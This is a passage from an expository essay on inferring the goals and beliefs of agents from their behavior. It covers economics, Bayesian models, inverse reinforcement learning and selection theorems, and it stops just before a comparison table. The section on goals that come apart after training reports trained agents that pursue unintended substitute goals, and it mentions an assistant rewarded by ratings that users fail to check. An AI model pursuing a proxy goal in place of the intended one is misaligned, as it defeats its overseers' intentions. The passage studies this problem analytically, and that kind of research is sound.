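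Dragonflies also use rules to catch prey. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) found that a perched dragonfly chases prey only if the combination of its apparent size and speed falls within a certain range, and times its takeoff to a prediction of when the prey will pass overhead. In flight, the dragonfly tries to keep the prey directly above it, its body in line with the prey's path and its eyes on the prey. So a prediction can help an animal follow a rule. We can't assume that other insects work the same way, since *Interception by two predatory fly species* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) explained the chases of two kinds of fly with a simple feedback rule.

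### Optimization in behavioral economics

Behavioral economists often criticize standard economic models for being psychologically unrealistic. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, argue that many behavioral models are no more realistic. Choosing between gambles as prospect theory describes would require a person to do the expected utility calculation with extra steps. They would have to transform every probability and payoff, multiply each pair, add up the products for each gamble and pick the gamble with the highest total. Berg and Gigerenzer call the history of such theories a "repair program" because, when people's choices contradicted one formula, theorists added another transformation to it instead of investigating how people choose.

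They make a similar complaint about Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of fairness, in which people maximize a utility function that includes the differences between their own payoffs and other people's. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. If someone refuses $2, and her utility is her own payoff minus α times the amount by which she is behind, then 2 − 6α must be less than 0, so α is more than 1/3. Saying that she refused because she dislikes being behind would then be circular, like explaining the traveler's indifference by her 0.75 for Bangkok.

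We can break this circle by testing the model on new offers. If we fix α at 0.5, the model predicts that she will refuse any offer below $2.50 and accept any above it. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that behavioral economists seldom run such tests and often show only that a model with more parameters fits existing data better, which it was bound to do.

Berg and Gigerenzer want models that predict new choices and also describe how people make them. An economist who, like Friedman, wants only predictions can ignore the second requirement, but then can't claim the model is psychologically realistic. The simple rules that Berg and Gigerenzer prefer have to meet the same standard, since a rule that fits people's choices might not be the one those people follow.

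### Bayesian just-so stories

Psychologists have a closely related dispute about Bayesian models of the mind. In these models, a person combines a *prior* (how probable each possibility was beforehand) with evidence from the senses, then picks the response with the best expected payoff. For example, people tend to see faint patterns as moving more slowly than they are. A Bayesian explanation is that most things in the world move slowly or not at all, so it makes sense to rely more on that prior when the evidence is weak.

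Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many such Bayesian explanations are "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. A theorist can adjust the prior, the assumed noise in the senses and the payoffs until the best response matches what people do. If faint patterns had looked faster, someone could have proposed a prior for fast motion. Bowers and Davis also complained that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler rules that might fit just as well.

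Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what most Bayesian models are for. The models describe the problem the mind has to solve and what a good solution would be, without specifying the mechanism. This approach follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why from the procedure it uses. On this view, a particular model can still be wrong, for instance if people do not respond to evidence as it predicts.

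The reply works for the as-if claim, but not for the claim that the brain stores a prior and multiplies it by something. It also doesn't answer the complaint about adjustable priors unless researchers measure the prior independently. In the motion example, they could do this by recording how fast things actually move across people's field of view.

### The transfer test

In 2009, Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a way to test the stronger claim that a system actually performs Bayesian calculations. They pointed out that nearly optimal performance is weak evidence for this, because a system that learns a separate response for each situation can perform just as well after enough practice. A Bayesian system keeps the prior, the evidence and the payoffs separate. If one of them changes, it should immediately be able to combine the new value with the others, whereas a system that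 has only learned responses will have to learn new ones.

Suppose someone has to say whether a faint signal is present. Let p be the probability of a signal, and let the strength of the evidence be the number of times more likely it is if there is a signal than if there isn't. The best rule is to say "yes" if the strength exceeds

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The person practices under the first three conditions in the table and then faces the fourth for the first time.

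| Condition | Probability of a signal | Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Practice | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Practice | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Test | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 |

Someone who has learned the prior and the costs separately can use 0.5 from the first trial, while someone who has memorized three thresholds has none for the new condition. The experimenter must look at the early trials, before people have time to relearn, and should give no feedback on them.

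People pass some tests of this kind. In experiments by Julia Trommershäuser, Maloney and Michael Landy, people had to touch a small target on a screen quickly and lost money if they hit a penalty area beside it. When the penalty changed, they shifted their aim with little sign of gradual learning, and their winnings were close to the maximum.

In 2020, Reneta Kiryakova and colleagues found less transfer. Their participants learned where targets usually appeared, then guessed the position of a hidden target from a cloud of dots. Partway through, the experimenters introduced a more widely scattered cloud, which was a less reliable guide. A Bayesian would immediately have relied on it less than on a tighter cloud they already knew, but the participants showed no significant difference. In a further experiment, participants did give the new cloud less weight after the researchers told them how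 much the targets' usual positions varied, though they were still far from the ideal.

A failure like this is hard to interpret, since someone might combine priors and evidence in a Bayesian way but misjudge how unreliable the new dots are. Success is more informative, but only if the combination is new. People have had years of practice at aiming near things they want to avoid, so even the pointing results might depend partly on responses learned before the experiment.

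## Why as-if descriptions fail when conditions change

A description that fits behavior under one set of conditions can fail under another, even if the system's aims stay the same. Economists faced this problem early because governments wanted them to predict the effects of untried policies.

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak used the example of a monopolist who pays a tax. To put numbers on it, suppose the firm can sell q thousand units for 12 − q dollars each. Each unit costs $2 to make, plus a $4 tax. The firm's profit in thousands of dollars is (12 − q)q − 2q − 4q = 6q − q², which is highest at q = 3. As long as the tax stays at $4, an observer can predict output just by assuming the firm will keep making 3,000 units.

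If the tax rises to $6, that prediction fails. A record of the firm's profits at different outputs would still be enough to predict the new output, because the new tax takes a further 2q from profit and leaves 4q − q², which is highest at q = 2. But if the government instead replaces the tax with one that takes half the firm's revenue, we need to know demand and cost separately. The firm's profit is then 4q − 0.5q², and its best output is 4. Another firm, which could charge only 11 − q dollars but had costs of $1 per unit, would have had the same record of profits under the $4 tax, but its best output would now be 4.5.

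Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, uses the name "Marschak's Maxim" for the idea that many policy questions can be answered without a complete model. They require only the combinations of the model's parameters that the policy leaves unchanged, which are often easier to estimate. Economists originally called a relationship "structural" if it stayed the same under a certain class of policy changes. This differs from a claim about a system's internal structure, because a relationship can stay the same under many changes without corresponding to any particular part of the system.

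### The Lucas critique

In Marschak's example, the firm simply reacts to the tax it faces. Lucas (1976) credited Marschak with anticipating much of the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, but was concerned with people who look ahead. The large forecasting models of the time implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Suppose output rises 0.5% above its trend for each percentage point of inflation that people did not expect. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. When it happens to be 3%, output is 0.5% above trend, and when it happens to be 1%, output is 0.5% below. A statistician who fits a line to these years will find that

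output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1,

and the fit may be excellent. According to the line, moving from 2% to 5% inflation will raise output by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5%. But once people expect 5%, the gain is 0.5 × (5 − 5) = 0. The −1 in the formula was there only because people expected 2%, and it has now become −2.5.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, sellers want to produce more only if the price of their own good has risen relative to other prices, but they can't observe the general price level directly. When their price is unexpectedly high, they have to guess how much of the surprise is relative. The best guess is the fraction

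θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Output then rises by θβ for each unit of surprise, where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a relative price rise that they believe is real. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.5. If a new policy makes the general price level more erratic and triples σ², the slope falls to 0.25.

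Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, because it depends on technology, such as how easily firms can store goods, and on how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ² to vary systematically with policy. As Heckman (1999) explains in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, economists in the 1970s began to call the parameters that generate behavior "deep", to distinguish them from the slopes that describe it. They hoped to estimate the deep parameters, work out what people would expect under a new policy, and calculate how those people would behave.

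A policy's effect can depend heavily on what people expect. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Other economists had analyzed it as if firms expected it to be permanent. If firms instead expect it to be available for an average of one year and then unavailable for an average of five, they will hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas estimated that the effect would then be about 4.5 times as large as in the earlier analysis, or somewhat less with realistic delays.

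He didn't deny that the existing models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters regularly refitted their equations and adjusted the intercepts to correct recent errors, which is a sensible way to follow a relationship that drifts. But a good forecasting record achieved this way is poor evidence about what will happen under a new policy.

### Do deep parameters stay the same?

The critique gives us a reason to distrust fitted lines, but it doesn't show that models built from preferences and expectations will do better. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested both kinds on US data from 1966 to 1997. In the fitted, backward-looking models, inflation and output depend on past values. Economists had derived the forward-looking models from the assumption that people and firms optimize and form rational expectations, so these models were supposed to survive a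 change of policy.

One such change came in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve adopted new operating procedures. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model with the same parameters for the whole period, then with separate parameters before and after the change. If the parameters had been constant, the probability of an improvement in fit as large as the one they found would have been about 0.35 for the backward-looking model, less than one in a trillion for the simplest forward-looking model, and 0.0015 for a version of it with more persistent shocks.

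The backward-looking model was not completely stable either. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming 1979, they found some evidence that its parameters had shifted. The simplest forward-looking model failed only in its intercepts, but it fitted so badly that a change in its slopes would have been hard to detect. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado later studied a newer family of models with explicit preferences and technology, and found that most of the parameters drifted, including some that were supposed to be deep. Heckman concluded in 1999 that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters.

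These results are consistent with Lucas's logic. If behavior depends on expectations and a policy changes them, the fitted line will shift. Estrella and Fuhrer emphasize that the size of the shift is an empirical question, and in this period it seems to have been modest. The failure of the forward-looking models is more interesting. A model that includes goals and beliefs is still a description of behavior, and economists can give it the wrong goals or be wrong about how people form their beliefs. Calling a parameter deep is a prediction that it will stay the same, and that prediction needs testing.

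### Two rewards that recommend the same policy

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observed policy is like the fitted line, and the reward is supposed to be the deep parameter. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most work in the field aimed only to reproduce good behavior in the environments the researchers had presented. Any reward that leads to the right policy is enough for that purpose, but the same reward can lead to the wrong policy in another environment.

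Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to the kitchen, where its task ends. The right door leads to an office, whose only other door leads to the kitchen. The robot loses 1 point each time it goes through a door, so going left scores −1 and going right scores −2.

To add a bonus without changing the best route, we can give each room a number called its *potential*, say 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the other two rooms. Each move earns the potential of the room the robot enters minus the potential of the room it leaves. The bonuses on any route from the hall to the kitchen add up to 5 − 0 = 5, so going left now scores 4 and going right scores 3. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this method, called *potential shaping*, never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment, provided the bonuses are adjusted if later rewards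 count for less.

A problem arises if we record the reward by room and door, as many methods do, instead of by which room the robot enters. In the hall, the left door is then worth −1 + 5 = 4 and the right door is worth −1. Leaving the office is worth 4. These numbers are correct for the current layout. But suppose builders swap the two doors in the hall, so that the left door leads to the office and the right door leads to the kitchen.

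| Reward | Original building: left / right | Doors swapped: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 / −2 | −2 / −1 |
| Bonus recorded by room entered | 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Bonus recorded by door | 4 / 3 | 8 / −1 |

With the bonus recorded by door, the robot should now go left and take the long way around, collecting the bonus twice. Nobody could have discovered this by watching it in the original building. The left door there was better by 1 point under all three rewards, so even a robot that sometimes made mistakes, but made bigger ones less often, would have behaved the same way under each.

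Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out in general which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. The remaining ambiguity may be harmless if we want a good policy for the same environment, but it may lead to a bad policy if the transitions change.

### Changing the environment to find the reward

An observer who can choose the environments can infer much more about an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever it lies on a shortest route to x. By moving the walls, an experimenter can find out that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

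Some ambiguity will remain whatever the experimenter does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states always lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no fixed zero or unit. The experimenter also can't rule out a constant reward, which fits any behavior. Amin and Singh prove that suitable experiments can remove all the other ambiguity, to any desired precision, if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. The method has two stages:

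1. Group the states into pairs. In each pair, let one action keep the agent where it is and the other move it to the partner state. Its choice reveals which state is at least as rewarding. Pair up the winners and repeat until one best state remains, then find the worst state in a similar way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state for good. Adjust the odds, halving the range of possible values each time, to find where its choice switches.

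The second stage is the traveler's choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam. It is fast because one environment can test all the states at once. With 1,024 states, it takes 10 environments to find the best state, at most 10 more to find the worst, and 7 more to estimate every other state's reward to within 1% of the range between the worst and best rewards.

Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic that anyone could change an environment so freely, so they also consider experimenters with fewer options. They simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the experimenter could only build walls. Even with the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in estimating a square's reward averaged more than 5. Observing the agent in a series of mazes was much more informative.

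The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and never changes, that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, and that the agent behaves optimally in each environment. An optimal agent must take the new transitions into account. The corridor planner with an outdated map didn't, and an experimenter who assumed it did would wrongly conclude that it liked the empty cell. If we drop the assumption of optimal behavior altogether, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described returns, however many environments the experimenter tries.

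If the assumptions hold, it seems reasonable to define the goal of the agent's behavior as the reward recovered in this way, because any reward that differs in more than scale and zero point would conflict with the agent's choices in some environment. But recovering a goal from behavior doesn't show that the agent represents it, since a large enough lookup table would give the experimenter the same answers.

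### When the observer doesn't know what the system believes

Amin and Singh's agent knows how each new environment works, and the observer has to find out the agent's reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies nearly the opposite problem, in which the observer knows what an AI system is trying to maximize but not what the system expects to happen under new conditions.

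Bellot and colleagues assume that the system acts on a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and therefore what would happen if someone set one of them to a fixed value. The system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in the environment where the observer has seen it, and that the observer has unlimited data on how each decision turns out there. The model is only a mathematical representation that matches the system's behavior. They make no claim about the system's actual architecture, so their results are about as-if descriptions.

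Their main example is a medical program that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. A cures two of the types and B cures three, so the program prescribes B. The hospital now wants to use the program for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows two causal models that the program might have.

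| Type | Blood pressure without second drug | Cured by, without second drug | Cured by, with second drug (model 1) | Cured by, with second drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | B | B | B |
| 2 | Unhealthy | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Unhealthy | A | B | A |
| 4 | Healthy | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Unhealthy | Neither | B | A |

The models make the same predictions for everything the observer has seen, but they differ for patients who take the second drug. In model 1, B cures 80% of these patients and A cures 20%. In model 2, A cures 80% and B cures 40%. A program that uses model 1 will keep prescribing B, while one that uses model 2 will switch to A.

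The data do narrow down the possibilities. The second drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients who have healthy blood pressure anyway. B cures all of these patients and A cures half. The data place no limits on what happens to the other 60%, so B must cure between 40% and 100% of all patients, and A between 20% and 80%. B could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues prove that limits calculated this way cannot be narrowed, because for each extreme, some causal model fits the data and reaches it.

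The limits are tighter if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure without the second drug, and B cured all of these patients while A cured half. Then among patients who took the second drug, B would cure at least 90% and A would cure at most 55% (half of the 90%, plus all of the other 10%). The observer could be sure that the program would not prescribe A. Data from several environments also help. But if the program's only information is that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision.

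Bellot and colleagues also relax some of their assumptions. If the program's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, B could be as much as 55 points worse than A, instead of 40. If the program really pursues its own notion of health, and at least 90% of the patients that B cures count as healthy by that notion, the gap could be as much as 64 points. If we know nothing about how the two notions are related, it could be as much as 100, and past behavior gives no information about the choice.

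Real observers will usually know less than the one in this example, since they seldom know a system's utility function or have unlimited data on every decision. The result therefore places a strong limit on what observers can learn from past behavior. They can still observe new behavior, for instance by giving the program some patients who take the second drug.

### Goals that come apart after training

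The same thing happened to the CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" described the same moves until the researchers moved the coin. In another of their experiments, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

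Rohin Shah and colleagues published more examples in 2022. One agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that did so, and learned to follow the expert. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, although it was losing points. They also gave the language model Gopher examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When the expression had no variables, Gopher still began with a question, such as "What's 6?"

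In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how the choice of training levels affects this. Training usually aims for a high average score, which allows an agent to ignore rare levels. If the intended goal and a substitute differ in only one level in a thousand, an agent that pursues the substitute can still get about 99.9% of the best possible average. They compared this with training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. They proved that an ideal version of this training rules out the problem in their setting. In their experiments in small grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust but did not always succeed.

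This approach is promising, but it works only if the training program can generate levels that separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had already thought of the right-hand end as a possible goal. Designing such a level is much harder when nobody has thought of the substitute goal.

### What the tests have to cover

An as-if description is good enough when we have tested it under the changes we care about. A hospital that will use the medical program only for the kinds of patients the program has already treated doesn't need to know which causal model it has. If the hospital plans to introduce the second drug, it can present the program with patients who take that drug and record what the program prescribes, without learning anything about how the program works.

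Tests of a system that learns also have to last long enough for the system to adapt. Suppose a government tries 5% inflation for a year while people still expect 2%. Output will rise by 1.5%, as the fitted line predicted, and the trial will seem to confirm that higher inflation brings a permanent gain. The line will fail only later, when people have changed their expectations.

To predict how a system will behave under changes that are too dangerous to try or that nobody foresees, we have to assume that something about it will stay the same, such as its goal or its beliefs about what causes what. The medical program's record is consistent with two sets of such beliefs, so we could not learn which set to assume by collecting more records of the same kind.

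## What selection theorems prove about internal structure

If we can't tell from past behavior which goals and beliefs to attribute to a system, knowing how the system came about might help. Evolution, markets and machine learning all tend to keep what works. If a system needs certain internal parts to work well enough to be kept, we can infer from its success that it has them. Wentworth set out a research program in *Selection Theorems* in the hope of making such inferences.

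Wentworth divides the subject into three questions. *Representation* concerns which components an agent has and what kind of thing each is, such as a utility function or a probability distribution. *Interfaces* concern what goes into and comes out of each component. *Embedding* concerns how these abstract components relate to the underlying system, for example which neurons or lines of code make up the utility function. A theorem usually assumes some of the answers and derives others.

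In the coherence theorems, the agent's representation is a utility function and a probability distribution, and its interfaces are observations as inputs and bets as outputs. On embedding, Wentworth writes only that the two functions relate to the agent's implementation "via behavioral equivalence", so how those functions relate to neurons or lines of code remains open.

### From better strategies to trained systems

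Coherence theorems compare strategies. One strategy *dominates* another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, and Wentworth expects selection to favor the dominating strategy "all else equal". A lot depends on that phrase. To conclude that training will actually produce the better strategy, we need at least these premises:

1. Training rewards the same thing that the theorem counts as doing better. The gym assistant wastes its user's money, but if its makers train it on user ratings and users don't notice, nothing pushes it to stop.
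2. The situations in which the worse strategy loses come up often enough in training to affect the score.
3. The network is large enough to carry out the better strategy, and doing so does not cost it more elsewhere.
4. The training method can reach the better strategy from where it starts, usually by small changes that each improve the score.
5. Training goes on for long enough.

The second premise failed for the CoinRun agents, which never trained on a level that separated the coin from the right-hand end.

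Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is only about which policy gets selected. The Kelly criterion, a result about repeated bets that Wentworth counts as a selection theorem, is an example. Suppose gamblers bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Those who stake everything on heads each time have the highest expected wealth, but after ten bets more than 99% of them are bankrupt. Those who stake a fifth of their money on heads each time grow about 2% richer per bet in the long run, faster than with any other fixed fraction. They behave as if they maximized the expected logarithm of their wealth, so we can expect a market to fill up with such gamblers. But they only need to follow the rule "stake a fifth", which doesn't involve a logarithm.

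### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the most famous attempt to say more. In its setup, a regulator observes a system's state and acts, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator's task is to make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the outcomes. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

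Suppose the regulator controls a room's temperature, as follows:

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

The best regulator heats in cold weather, switches off in mild weather and cools in hot weather. The room is then always at 20° and the entropy is 0.

Conant and Ashby proved that a best regulator, if it isn't needlessly complicated, always takes the same action in a given state of the system. If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. A best regulator therefore produces one outcome per state, and if several actions lead to that outcome, using more than one of them is a needless complication. Its actions are then a function of the system's states,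 and Conant and Ashby call this a model.

But the function can be constant. Suppose the regulator has a fourth action, sealing the room, which keeps it at 15° in any weather. If it always seals the room, the temperature has an entropy of 0, the best possible result, and the regulator never has to observe the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model. Sealing the room would count as perfect regulation even if it kept the temperature at 60°, because entropy doesn't measure whether outcomes are good. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), thought the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. Of the five claims, the theorem guarantees no more than the weakest, that the behavior fits a model.

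Wentworth's repair adds a premise about the regulator's structure. The regulator must compress its observations into a summary before it receives the problem it has to solve. For example, one clerk reads the weather instruments in the morning and leaves a note for another, who later learns the price of renting a tarpaulin and decides whether to rent it. Without it, rain would ruin $100 worth of goods. If the readings imply a 30% chance of rain, the tarpaulin is worth up to $30, and if they imply 40%, up to $40. At a price of $35, renting is worthwhile only in the second case, so the two mornings need different notes. Since the price could be anything, the notes must differ whenever the probabilities do. If the notes also contain nothing superfluous, two mornings with the same probability get the same note. The note is therefore equivalent to the probability of rain given the readings.

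This result does establish something about internal structure. The note encodes a belief, and the system uses it, because the readings can affect the decision only through the note. But the theorem assumes that the note exists. For a trained network, we would first have to look inside and find such a bottleneck, and then the theorem could help explain what the bottleneck contains.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

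Richens and colleagues make no assumption about structure and a much stronger one about performance. Their agent sees the complete state of its environment, which has finitely many states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. It accepts goals made up of as many as n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, as well as goals that offer a choice between several such sequences. On every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An outsider can then calculate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

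√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The key step of the proof is to find where the agent switches from one choice to the other, as with the traveler and the lotteries. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability P. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. Both involve pressing the button ten times, but in one the door must open at most r times, and in the other more than r times. Each way begins with a different action, so the agent's first action shows which one it chose.

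When r is 0, "more than r" is usually the better bet, and when r is 10, "at most r" is certain to succeed. An optimal agent switches from the first bet to the second when r reaches the median number of openings. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so the agent switches at r = 7. An outsider who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow the range. An agent that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound includes δ.

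Agents don't need to be very good for this to work. If P is 0.5, an optimal agent with 51-step goals reveals it to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one, but on 5,001-step goals, reveals it to within about 0.03. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent with 51-step goals is 0.02, twice P itself, so the agent could contain very little information about that event.

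The long goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an outsider can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at reaching states in the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

They tested a version of their algorithm in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

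This establishes the second claim on the list, that the model is recoverable. In their conclusion, Richens and colleagues go further and argue that the agent's activations must encode a world model because its policy is a function of those activations. This doesn't follow in the sense of "encoded" used for the third claim. To estimate P, the outsider has to run the agent once for each value of r and compare the results. In any single run, the agent only has to get one comparison right. A table with an entry for each goal would output "more than 6" in one run and "at most 7" in another, and its internal state would never contain anything close to 0.7. The table as a whole determines P only in the sense that someone could work it out by consulting all the relevant entries.

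The theorem is also supposed to bear on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior needs no explicit representations of it. Richens and colleagues have a good reply to anyone who hoped to get general competence without learning how the world works, since their agent's policy contains that information in some form. But the theorem is compatible with Brooks's claim about explicit representations, which concerns the agent's internal structure.

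### What memory has to keep apart

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent can't see everything. Nayebi (2026) studies this case in *What Capable Agents Must Know* and also weakens the assumption about performance. The agent no longer has to do well on every goal, but its average *regret* has to be low. Regret on a task is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

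Each task is a bet on whether an event will follow specified actions, for example whether the agent will see a door after taking two steps forward. The agent bets for or against the event, the actions are carried out whatever it bet, and it succeeds if the bet was right.

Suppose a robot can be in either of two corridors that look the same from where it stands. Given how it got there, the chance of a door ahead is 0.9 in one corridor and 0.1 in the other. If the robot's memory is in the same state in both, it must bet the same way in both. Always betting on a door gives it no regret in the first corridor, but in the second it succeeds with probability 0.1 when 0.9 was possible, a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89. Its average regret over the two corridors is 0.44. Betting at random gives a regret of 1 − 0.5/0.9 in each corridor, which is also 0.44, and any other mix of the two bets gives the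 same average. The robot can do better only if its memory differs between the corridors.

In general, if the chance of the event is at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another, an agent with the same memory of both has an average regret of at least

2γ / (1 + 2γ)

on that pair. If a tenth of the evaluation consists of such cases, confusing all of them costs at least 0.044 in average regret, so an agent that scores better than that must keep some of them apart.

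This theorem does prove something about the system's internal structure. The memory encodes which kind of history the agent has had, because someone who read the memory could tell. The agent also uses this distinction in a coarse sense, because if we replaced the robot's whole memory from one corridor with the memory from the other, it would change its bet. The record can't be in the environment, as the ants' scent trail is, because the theorem compares histories that end with the same observation.

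But a distinction is much less than a world model. A robot that stored every observation would satisfy the theorem without working out any probabilities. The theorem also doesn't show which part of the memory holds the distinction, and it applies only to distinctions that the bets test. If every event in the evaluation were likely, a robot could do well by always betting "yes", so Nayebi has to assume that the evaluation includes both clearly likely and clearly unlikely events. This assumption closes the loophole that the good regulator theorem left open.

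Simple bets also don't always reveal an agent's probabilities. Suppose a screen is about to show either all zeros or all ones, and zeros are more likely. The best bet on every possible event is the same whether the probability of zeros is 0.6 or 0.9, so an outsider can't tell which it is, even from a perfect record of bets. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, much as we compared bets on rain with bets on numbered tickets. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that makes no mistakes, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. This method extends recovery to agents with a limited view. Santiago Cifuentes published another extension in 2026, which, according to Nayebi, covers goals that are themselves fully observed.

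Some of Nayebi's other conclusions have names that suggest more than the proofs establish. One is that agents facing a mixture of conditions need persistent variables "resembling functional primitives of emotion". The proof shows only that memory must differ between two conditions whenever they call for opposite bets, and a single stored bit could be enough. Another is "informational modularity", for agents whose tasks fall into separate groups. The proof shows that memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each group, but not that the agent stores them in separate modules.

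### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the original theorem's aim of covering every good regulator but change what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations, called a *regulating set*, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then interprets each state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

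For example, a thermostat controls a heater that is either on or off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater on if the room is at 19° or below, and off if it is at 20° or above. The observer wants the room to stay between 18° and 21°. One regulating set pairs "on" with 18° and 19°, and "off" with 20° and 21°. So when the heater is on, the observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 18° or 19°.

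These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Someone who knew the room was at 18° or 19° and the heater was on would expect 19° or 20° a minute later. If the sensor then reported 20° or above, they would conclude that the room was at exactly 20°. The thermostat switches to "off", which the observer reads as "20° or 21°". This belief is less precise but still true, and the loss of precision is acceptable because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They prove that every good regulator can be interpreted this way, and that the attributed beliefs always imply that things are as they should be.

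The proof is short because the beliefs and the regulating set are the same thing in different notation. The pair never leaves the set exactly when, whatever the agent now believes, its next belief will contain the next state of the environment. The proof requires no further assumption about the agent.

However, the observer has a lot of freedom in choosing an interpretation. The thermostat also has a smaller regulating set, which pairs "on" with 19° alone and "off" with 20° alone. On that interpretation, the same thermostat is always certain of the temperature. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, and say the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

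They also point out that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it can have only one belief, which never changes, however complicated the environment is. A detective who eliminates suspects as the evidence comes in is at the other extreme. The theorem can apply to every regulator because it covers both cases. For a doorstop, it supports only the claim of fit. For a thermostat, it supports a little more, because if we know that the system is in the regulating set, we can infer something about the temperature from the heater switch. So an attributed belief can correspond to encoded information, but we have to examine the particular agent to find out whether it does.

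### Why none of these results implies search

The table compares the four theorems. For each there is a system that satisfies its assumptions without generating options and scoring them.

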